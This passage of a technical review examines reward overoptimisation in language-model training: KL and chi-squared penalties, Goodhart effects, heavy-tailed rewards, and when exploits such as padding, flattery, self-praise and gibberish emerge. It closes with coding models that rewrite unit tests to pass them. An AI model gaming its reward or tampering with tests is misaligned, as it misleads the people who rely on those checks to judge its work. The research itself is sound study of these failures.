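However, a fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues measured this fall on separate test data and found that as it grew, win rate again rose and then declined, so some of the fall accompanied better summaries.

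### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak for this problem because it depends on the logarithm of π/π₀. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = ½ Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )².

A policy that always writes a response with a reference probability of one in a billion has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference and a chi-squared divergence of about 500 million.

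The two penalties therefore allow very different optimal policies. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, a KL penalty may let a response become about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as under the reference policy. Adding the chi-squared term lowers that limit to about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues apply this penalty without a reward model by changing one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀) and clips very large margins. They keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and then the formula that expresses the reward in terms of the policy no longer holds.

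They illustrate the benefit with four responses. For a dataset of 100 preference pairs, the reference policy writes a safe response half the time, a great one 0.5 per cent of the time, a bad one 0.5 per cent of the time and a useless one otherwise. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for the great one and 0 for the other two. The great and bad responses are so rare that the dataset may well contain neither. If so, a reward model that swaps their rewards fits the data as well as the correct one. Suppose training produces that reward model.

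| Policy trained on the wrong reward | λ | Safe | Bad | Mean true reward | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 83% | 9% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| χPO | 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.54 |

At λ = 0.1, DPO ends up worse than the reference policy. It also makes the safe response rarer even though that response is in the data, the pattern Rafailov and colleagues describe. Raising λ to 0.21 brings DPO to the same KL as χPO, but DPO still gives the bad response three times as often as χPO does. So the form of the penalty affects how much a policy exploits an error, even at equal KL and with the same reward model.

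Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for χPO. The number of preference pairs it needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas the number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, that human preferences follow the log-odds rule, and that λ is set suitably. Nobody knows how to choose λ from the data for the best version of the guarantee. The guarantee covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors from labellers who consistently prefer the wrong thing.

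The proof uses the coverage coefficient C, which is also useful for comparing optimisers. C is the average of π/π₀ over the policy's own responses, and equals 1 + 2χ². A reward model's average error on a policy's responses is at most √C times its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. For best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, C is about 500, so the error can be at most 22 times as large. A policy that samples from the reference policy half the time, and otherwise writes one particular response with a reference probability of about one in 540,000, is also 5.9 nats away. Its C is about 136,000, so the error can be up to 368 times as large. The reward model may happen to be right about that response, but the KL distance doesn't show how much the average error depends on it.

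## Why true quality falls, and how much KL the data can support (2022 to 2026)

The proxy reward is true quality plus the reward model's error. Optimisation selects for both, so the effect on true quality depends on how large the error can get and whether it is related to quality. A separate question is how much quality any policy could gain from a given set of comparisons, however well it used them.

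Selecting for error is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with a taxonomy that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. Two of its categories are regressional Goodhart, which means selecting for noise in the measure, and extremal Goodhart, which means pushing the measure to values so extreme that its usual relation to quality no longer holds.

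### Noise slows improvement

Suppose the quality V of the reference policy's responses is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is V + X, where the error X is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance τ². Among responses with a proxy reward of u, the average quality is

E[V | V + X = u] = u / (1 + τ²).

With τ² = 1, responses that score 4 have an average quality of 2. The proxy overstates quality by a factor of two, but responses that score 5 are still better on average than those that score 4.

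The KL-penalised optimum behaves in the same way. It multiplies each response's probability by exp((V + X)/λ), which is exp(V/λ) times exp(X/λ). The factor for V is the same with or without noise, so at a given λ the average quality is 1/λ however noisy the proxy is. But noise increases the KL distance, to (1 + τ²)/(2λ²). In terms of d, the square root of KL,

gold = d · √(2/(1 + τ²)),

proxy = d · √(2(1 + τ²)).

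At 8 nats, the gold and proxy rewards are both 4 without noise. With noise at τ² = 1, the gold reward is 2.8 and the proxy reward is 5.7. Both rewards are linear in d, so noise lowers the slope of the gold reward but can't make it negative. This is why Gao and colleagues see regressional Goodhart in the α term of their scaling laws, where α is lower than the slope of the proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much the same. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. The taxonomy's remaining category, adversarial Goodhart, covers a policy that manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the scaling laws might not hold once models can.

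### Errors that grow with distance

Since the gold curves did fall, either the noise was not of this simple kind or something else caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, which they associate with the β term.

An invented example shows how such an error can escape notice. Let L be a response's length, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and suppose L is Gaussian and true quality is L − 0.1L². Quality rises with length up to L = 5 and then falls. A straight line fitted to the reference policy's responses has a slope of 1, so the reward model scores each response as L, up to a constant. This score accounts for 98 per cent of the variance in quality. It ranks two responses wrongly only if their L values sum to more than 10, which is true of fewer than one pair in a trillion. A dataset of 300,000 perfectly labelled comparisons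 would almost certainly contain no sign of the error.

The KL-penalised optimum for this proxy shifts the average length to 1/λ, and the gain in gold reward is 1.41d − 0.2d², the same form as the 2022 law for best-of-n. Gold reward peaks at 2.5 above its starting value at 12.5 nats and falls back to that value by 50 nats.

Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to the proxy moves this peak from 12.5 to 25 nats without changing its height. A peak at a higher KL therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model is better.

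The example also shows why retraining the reward model during a run can help. A straight line fitted to responses with an average length of 5 has a slope of zero, so the new reward model gives no reward for further length. In Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining, all the benefit comes through the β term, and retraining does not reduce regressional Goodhart.

### Heavy-tailed errors

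Noise can do more harm if very large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0.

The probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws meet this condition, but Gaussian and exponential distributions do not.

Their construction starts with a high threshold t for the proxy reward. A new policy gives responses above t a total probability of p = c/t, for some constant c, and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. The responses above t each score at least t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. If their total probability under the reference policy was q, and p is small, the KL distance is about p · ln(p/q). The table uses c = 10 and compares a power law, P(X > x) = x⁻³,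 with an exponential, P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ.

| Tail of the proxy reward | Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Gain in average proxy reward | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Power law | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Exponential | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the same gain in proxy reward takes less and less KL as the threshold t rises. If the share of extreme responses shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, the average proxy reward grows without limit while KL goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise above the reference policy's average in that limit. They call this growth in proxy reward without any gain in quality catastrophic Goodhart.

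The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy that generates text token by token can produce any distribution over texts. A model with a limited context length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but the theory is still relevant if they look heavy-tailed up to very large values.

A training run may never find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think a run is more likely to find one when the algorithm holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive λ did, because making rare exploits more extreme then raises the reward without increasing KL. A bounded reward, such as an LLM judge's grade from 1 to 10, can't cause catastrophic Goodhart, but it can still cause ordinary overoptimisation, as in the four-type example, where the highest reward is 3.

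### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, while Starling's were ambiguous because of an outlier. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat looked roughly Gaussian.

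Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found was extremely improbable, and its score was unremarkable. A policy that wrote it once in every hundred responses, and otherwise matched Llama 2, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. For the same KL, a policy could instead produce only the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama 2's responses by reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails.

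Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy on purpose. While training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. This preserves every ranking but stretches the extremes. After this change, with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model no longer rose steadily with the proxy reward.

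Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes both KL and a close relative of the chi-squared penalty, gave a steadier relation. But Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty's coefficient at 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so some of the improvement may come from the penalty's strength rather than its form.

Best-of-n avoids this failure because it uses only rankings, so stretching the rewards changes none of its choices.

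### Errors related to quality

If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the drops in true quality seen in 2022. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors were related to quality, in that features that led a reward model to overrate a response also made the response worse. They allow for other explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models were heavy-tailed even though the open ones are not.

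Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can cause true quality to decline. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality V is Gaussian with variance 1. The proxy reward equals V when V is below −1 or above 1, and V plus Gaussian noise with variance 4 in between. The table shows what happens to a policy that samples only responses whose proxy reward is above some threshold.

| Threshold | Share of responses that pass | KL distance (nats) | Average quality |
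|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 6.7 | 0.41 |

Quality falls by more than half after 1 nat because mediocre responses whose scores are inflated by error displace good ones. As the threshold rises, average quality tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Among the mediocre responses, the better ones can pass with slightly smaller errors, and this advantage becomes decisive at very high thresholds. Their main point still holds, because quality would rise without limit if the errors were independent and light-tailed.

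How far quality falls helps identify the kind of error in the proxy reward. Errors independent of true quality can't push average quality below its starting value if the policy simply favours responses with higher proxy rewards, as best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum do, because a better response is always at least as likely to score highly. If these errors are heavy-tailed, quality can rise and then fall back to its starting value. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths run, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent, so either the judge's errors were related to correctness, or training harmed the policy in some way that the reward didn't favour.

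True quality also falls in best-of-n experiments that measure it with exact answer checkers, where neither training nor a faulty gold model can be the cause. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested best-of-n with n up to 1,024, or 5.9 nats, on maths and multiple-choice questions, using three policies and four reward models. Accuracy typically rose and then fell. The paper uses "heavy tails" to describe prompts on which many responses score close to a fixed maximum, which is not the property Kwa and colleagues studied.

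### A ceiling set by the data

A perfect learning method would still have limited information about which responses are good. Aouad and colleagues calculate this limit in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons, and the reference policy chooses without regard to reward. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can then raise the average gold reward by at most

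σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once using the budget and once using the data. The budget part uses a standard inequality, which holds for any function f of the outcome:

average of f under the new policy ≤ KL + ln( average of e^f under the reference policy ).

Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. For Gaussian rewards the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so dividing by t gives

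gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With heavy-tailed rewards, the average of e^f would be infinite and this argument would fail.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response in the comparisons. If rewards are Gaussian, that response's reward is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above μ, however the reward model uses the labels.

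Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. Their method compares every pair in a small set of responses, which gives the set's full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the set would contain about 775 responses. For large datasets and budgets, the guaranteed gain is at least about 71 per cent of the ceiling. The result has the same form when labels are noisy, but approaching it takes more comparisons.

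### What ten times more data buys

The two limits are equal when K = ln(1 + 2pM), so Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the available gain, and a larger one does not raise the ceiling. With p = 1 per cent, the numbers are as follows.

| Comparisons M | Largest useful budget (nats) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
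| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats to the useful budget. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the ceiling by only 12 per cent.

These numbers can't be used directly as settings for a training run, because nobody has measured p, and a tenfold error in p shifts the budget as much as a tenfold error in M. The model also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, while a real reward model generalises from one response to another. Some of the KL in PPO comes from changes that don't affect reward. Stiennon and colleagues' final reward model was trained on roughly 64,000 comparisons. The largest useful budget for that many comparisons would be 11.8 nats even with p = 1, but their policy did well at 18 nats.

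### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on M in the experiment described earlier, where a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts for three proxy sizes, using both best-of-n and reweighted responses.

√(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with exact labels, for every proxy size and both methods, and 95 to 96 per cent with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. ln M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as √(ln M), but it was significantly worse for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

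Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, and the number of prompts ranged from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest, so the results can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL distance at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the advice about budgets. If that advice is right, the peak should move by about ln 500, or 6.2 nats, between the smallest and largest datasets.

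Aouad and colleagues examined gold rewards on four prompts and found them skewed, not Gaussian, so the law seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions. They leave human labels to future work.

### Why the ceiling is flat and the curves fall

The ceiling levels off as K increases, whereas gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments falls. These results are compatible because the ceiling applies to the best possible use of the data. A policy doesn't have to use all of a larger KL budget, so the best achievable gain can't go down. The 2022 curves show what policies achieved by optimising one particular proxy, which may reward them for using KL to produce worse responses.

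A proxy would avoid a decline in gold reward if it scored each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, as the proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof does. A response that the comparisons give no information about gets the average score μ. For any policy, the expected proxy and gold rewards are then equal. A larger KL budget can only raise the best proxy reward, so gold reward never falls.

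Trained reward models instead extrapolate from familiar responses, and may give a very high score to a response unlike any in the comparisons. In the length example, the score keeps rising linearly, and a policy that follows it loses all its gains by 50 nats. With the same reward model and data, a policy that stopped at 12.5 nats would keep its gains.

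## Which exploits appear first (2023 to 2026)

In a common account of reward hacking, exploits appear in a fixed order. Policies first pad and format their answers, then flatter the user or praise their own work, and finally repeat themselves or write gibberish. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a similar progression from padding and agreement to fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the judge, and then to tampering with tests or tools. It links the later stages to more capable policies and stronger optimisation, but gives no training steps or KL distances for them.

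*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that the known hacks mostly work through readable language, such as padding and sycophancy. Gibberish could be rare in published reports because it appears late, because researchers stop their runs before it appears, or because policies seldom sample it. Telling these explanations apart requires data on when exploits appear.

### How much of the gain is length

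In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three tasks: WebGPT (general questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes) and RLCD (assistant dialogues with machine-generated preferences). They sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. A gain within a band can't come from responses moving between bands, so they attributed the rest of the total gain to length.

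| Task | Mean length before and after PPO at λ = 0.04 (tokens) | Share of reward gain due to length, λ = 0.04 | Share of reward gain due to length, λ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 98% | 85% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 47% | 44% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 73% | 81% |

Length clearly mattered, but these figures don't show that it came first. A stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to its start, so if length were an early exploit and others later contributed more, length's share of the reward gain would be larger at λ = 0.12 than at λ = 0.04. That was true only on RLCD. On WebGPT, weakening the penalty raised the total gain from 0.20 to 0.82, and nearly all of the extra reward came from longer answers. The WebGPT and Stack estimates at λ = 0.04 are rough because few answers after training were as short as those before it. Stack answers also started near the length limit, so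 they had little room to grow.

Longer answers are not always worse. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards answers only for being close to a target length, and trained again. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the reference policy 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack and 64 per cent on RLCD. The real reward models gave 58, 58 and 63 per cent. Any bias the annotators have towards length can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the reference policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons, whereas the length-trained policy won 56 per cent with 118 tokens. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained policy wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD and won less often. Padding becomes an exploit only where extra length stops helping, so a rise in average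 length doesn't by itself show when the exploit began.

Length can be exploited early because every policy's responses already vary in length. Under the natural gradient, the idealised update introduced earlier, a small step of size ε changes the average of any feature f by about ε · Cov(f, r), where r is the reward and the covariance is taken over the current policy's responses. A reward that favours longer responses therefore raises the average length from the first step. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

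A lone bracket or a boast is different because a response either has it or lacks it. If a share p of responses has the pattern, and those responses score Δ higher on average than the others, the covariance between the pattern's presence and reward is p(1 − p)Δ. When p is one in a thousand, this is tiny even if Δ is large.

More direct evidence on KL comes from the regression by Rafailov and colleagues, in which length predicted a response's log-ratio, ln(π/π₀), better for smaller policies and smaller KL budgets. Their hypothesis is that a policy with little capacity or a small budget relies on simple features. (The survey by Wang and colleagues cites the same paper for length shortcuts at higher training budgets, whereas this regression found the closest relation at lower ones.)

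The regression supports the first stage of the common account, but it measures the share of variance that length explains, which can fall even as length's effect grows. Suppose that at a small budget length contributes a standard deviation of 1 nat to the log-ratio and everything else contributes 0.5. Length then explains 80 per cent of the variance. If these contributions grow to 2 and 3 nats at a larger budget, length explains only 31 per cent, although its effect has doubled. Part of the relation between length and the log-ratio may also be arithmetic, since the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. These policies also learned from fixed preference pairs, so the results provide little evidence about what a policy finds by sampling.

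### One planted bias at a time

To time exploits other than length, researchers need to know what the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training environment in which they plant the error themselves. An LLM judge grades each answer against a written rubric, which gives the clean reward. Another judge looks for one chosen pattern, and the proxy reward is

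clean reward + α · b,

where b is 1 if the judge finds the pattern and 0 otherwise. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clean reward differed from human scores by 0.095 on average in a small check. It serves as the gold reward, although it is also part of the proxy, so the gap between the two reveals only the planted error and none of the judge's own biases.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested four biases, one per run, on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions, for a total of eight settings. The lexical bias rewards particular words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free". The tone bias rewards kindly closing phrases, the format bias rewards a rigid structure (in three parts on one task), and the self-praise bias rewards statements that the answer is good. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and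 both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

They defined onset using two signals that must both pass a threshold at the same step. One is the reward gap, the average difference between proxy and clean reward. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers earned the bonus. The other is prevalence, which is how common the pattern is among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, as counted by text-matching rules. They averaged both signals over five neighbouring steps, then paired each of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four prevalence thresholds (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent). Each of the 12 pairs gives the earliest step at which both signals pass. The onset is the step that comes up most often, or the earliest such step if there is a tie.

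The prevalence signal is easier to pass than it looks because an answer with the bonus needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to enter the high-scoring group, while an answer without it needs 0.99. The group therefore contains a disproportionate share of exploits, and the gap better indicates how common the pattern is overall.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Range over the 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
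|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |

On VerInstruct, the format exploit appeared before self-praise, which agrees with the common account, and the tone exploit never appeared. On HealthBench, a kindly tone came first and the policy never learned the format exploit, which does not fit that account. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the two missing exploits were too rare in their domains for the policy to find, and that longer training might have produced them.

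The ranges show how much the onset depends on the choice of threshold within one run, but not how much it would change with a new seed. Wang, Hao and colleagues report no repeat runs, and they do not report the KL distances needed to place the onsets on a KL axis.

Self-praise, the last exploit to appear, also harmed performance the most. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with a planted bias, it scored 44.4 with the lexical bias, 43.2 with the tone bias and 36.1 with the self-praise bias. Self-praise was also the most harmful bias on VerInstruct, as measured by a separate test of instruction following.

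### Why some biases take longer

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the differences in onset by how a pattern relates to success at the task. Let B mean that an answer has the pattern and T that its clean reward is above 0.5. From the first 60 steps of each run they computed the odds ratio

OR = [ P(B|T) / (1 − P(B|T)) ] / [ P(B|not T) / (1 − P(B|not T)) ].

Suppose 400 of 1,000 early answers succeed, and 8 of the successes and 22 of the failures contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 8/392, or 0.020, among successes and 22/578, or 0.038, among failures. The odds ratio is 0.54, close to the measured values for self-praise. A ratio above 1 would mean that the pattern tends to accompany good answers, so training on the task would also reinforce the pattern.

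Within each task, a lower odds ratio always went with a later onset. If the order were random, this would happen on both tasks one time in 36, so the evidence is suggestive, but the proposed mechanism looks too weak to explain all of the delay. In the invented example, 27 per cent of answers with self-praise succeed, against 40 per cent of those without. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, answers with self-praise lose 0.14 in clean reward and gain 0.5 from the bonus, a net advantage of 0.36. Under the idealised update, the log-odds of a pattern grow in proportion to this advantage, so self-praise would take about 1.4 times as long to spread as an equally common pattern with an odds ratio of 1. On VerInstruct, it took four times as long as the lexical bias.

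A difference in starting frequency could explain much of the rest. The odds ratio doesn't reflect frequency, since it can be 1 whether a pattern appears in half of all answers or one in ten thousand. Lyu and colleagues base their forecasts on exposure, a measure that includes frequency.

The odds ratio also transfers poorly between tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated the VerInstruct format run and the HealthBench lexical run with smaller and larger bonuses.

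| Bonus α | Format on VerInstruct: onset | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio | Lexical on HealthBench: onset | Lexical on HealthBench: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 133 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 70 | 0.87 |

At bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias had the higher odds ratio but appeared much later than the lexical bias. At 0.5, the odds ratios from the first 60 steps were in the predicted order, but those from the first 30 steps were reversed (1.01 for format and 0.78 for lexical). The HealthBench tone bias appeared at step 68, so an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps gives hardly any advance warning in that run.

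The other factor is how hard a pattern is to write, which Wang, Hao and colleagues connect with growth after onset. They asked Qwen3-4B directly to produce each pattern, in 300 trials per bias. It succeeded every time with the lexical pattern, 99 per cent of the time with tone, 95 per cent with self-praise and 66 per cent with format. Format was also the only exploit that spread slowly. With a bonus of 0.5, the lexical pattern on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 per cent prevalence in 18 steps, while the format pattern on VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent. Changing the bonus barely affected how fast the format pattern grew. Only one of the four patterns was hard to write, so the evidence for this explanation is a single contrast. Difficulty can't explain onset, because self-praise was easy to write and appeared last.

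When an exploit spreads slowly, its place in the order depends on the threshold used to define onset. If the format pattern had continued to spread at the same pace, it would have reached half of the answers at around step 590. Self-praise took off at step 478 and then spread quickly, so it might have reached that level sooner. *SimHack* defines onset as the point where half of all responses exploit the reward, and using that definition could reverse the order of format and self-praise.

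A larger bonus can also make the measured onset earlier without changing the policy's behaviour much. The format pattern reached 30 per cent prevalence at step 311 or 312 with all three bonuses, yet its onset moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew. A likely reason is that the gap thresholds are fixed amounts of reward. For the gap to reach 0.08, 27 per cent of answers must receive the bonus when α is 0.3, but only 8 per cent when α is 1.

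### Sequences within a run

CHERRL ranks exploits across runs, but no policy in these runs could choose between planted biases. A judge with several biases might give a different order, because an early exploit changes which answers the policy samples next. The order across runs can also depend on whether it is measured in training steps or in nats of KL, since separate runs can be at different KL distances at the same step. Within one run, KL usually grows with training, so exploits tend to appear in the same order by either measure.

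One CHERRL run may contain an unplanned sequence of exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues also gave AI auditors sanitised training logs and asked them to date the start of the hacking without seeing the clean reward. In the HealthBench self-praise run, an auditor based on Claude Haiku chose step 158, about 300 steps before self-praise took hold, and attributed the hacking to growing length. CHERRL scores this as an error, but an auditor might report the same thing if the policy had padded its answers first. Wang, Hao and colleagues do not report testing this.

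In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked many patterns within the same run. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy for 200 steps on two tasks (counselling replies and short stories), each with its own frozen reward model. Some runs used the reward model alone. In others, a language model read 32 sampled responses every five steps and could add one penalty for a pattern that the reward model seemed to reward. A judge then subtracted 0.5 for each penalised pattern in a response.

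With the reward model alone, proxy reward kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. The counselling benchmark, on which an LLM grades simulated sessions from 1 to 6, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. Story quality fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100. By the end, over 90 per cent of counselling replies contained at least one of the 20 patterns identified in the penalised run. The average reply contained more than four, almost three times the starting average of about one and a half.

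Other habits were almost entirely new. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 per cent, and nearly all the stories came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's reasoning also changed, even though the reward model did not score it. In the story task, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

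The patterns accumulated here, whereas the common account implies that they replace one another in stages. Baldo and colleagues describe late replies that were longer and combined several habits, such as opening with "Okay" and closing with a choice of two options.

The steps at which penalties were added to the list are the closest evidence in their data for the order in which exploits appeared. For stories, the penalty for pseudo-profound dialogue came at step 10, garbled text at step 15 and excessive length at step 25. For counselling, the first penalty, at step 5, was for crediting clients with insights they had not expressed, which resembles flattery. A penalty for padded explanations followed at step 25. Both lists contradict the common account, even though the instructions to the language model named length inflation as a typical pattern to look for.

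These dates are still weak evidence of when each pattern first appeared. The list could gain only one penalty at a time, so patterns that were present together had to enter it one after another. Each new penalty then changed what the policy learned. Overuse of dashes, for example, entered the list at step 152 but may have been common long before.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counselling reward model to prefer replies without the patterns they had found. Training against the new model again led to a decline, and most of the penalties were different. The second penalty was for replies of a word or two, almost the opposite of padding.

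### Rewards that change the order

A length exploit can make solutions longer or shorter, depending on the reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies with a judge that checks the steps of a solution. When the reward included the share of correct steps alongside other terms, policies split simple operations into many small steps. When the reward divided correct steps by total steps without a suitable penalty, they put the whole solution into one step, because one correct step out of one earns a perfect score. When the format rules were looser, they appended unrelated problems they had already solved.

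Blocking one exploit can also make another appear sooner. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge wrote very long replies, repeated recent turns and reaffirmed details for no reason. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of the simpler exploits but introduced others. The order in which exploits appear after such fixes depends on the fixes as well as the original judge.

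Length exploits can also appear late. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy wrote critiques and earned reward for matching those written by people. Late in an extended run, it began to repeat identical critiques, so padding and repetition appeared together. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which a Qwen3 model earned reward for choosing the better of two research ideas and using the right format. Near step 24,000, its outputs suddenly grew much longer and its reward dropped sharply. The exploit appeared after this failure, when the outputs shrank to 9 tokens with no reasoning and the reward recovered.

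The clearest sequence within a run comes from coding, where the reward was a set of unit tests instead of a reward model. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems and let them edit the test function. For about the first 10 steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then turned to solving the problems until about step 25, when they began to succeed by replacing the tests with simple print statements. Rewritten tests dominated from then on.

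Tampering with tests is the highest level in the survey's hierarchy, which policies should reach as they become more capable and optimisation intensifies. These small models tried it immediately, but first succeeded at least 15 steps later. Here too, the order depends on whether onset means trying an exploit or earning reward from it.

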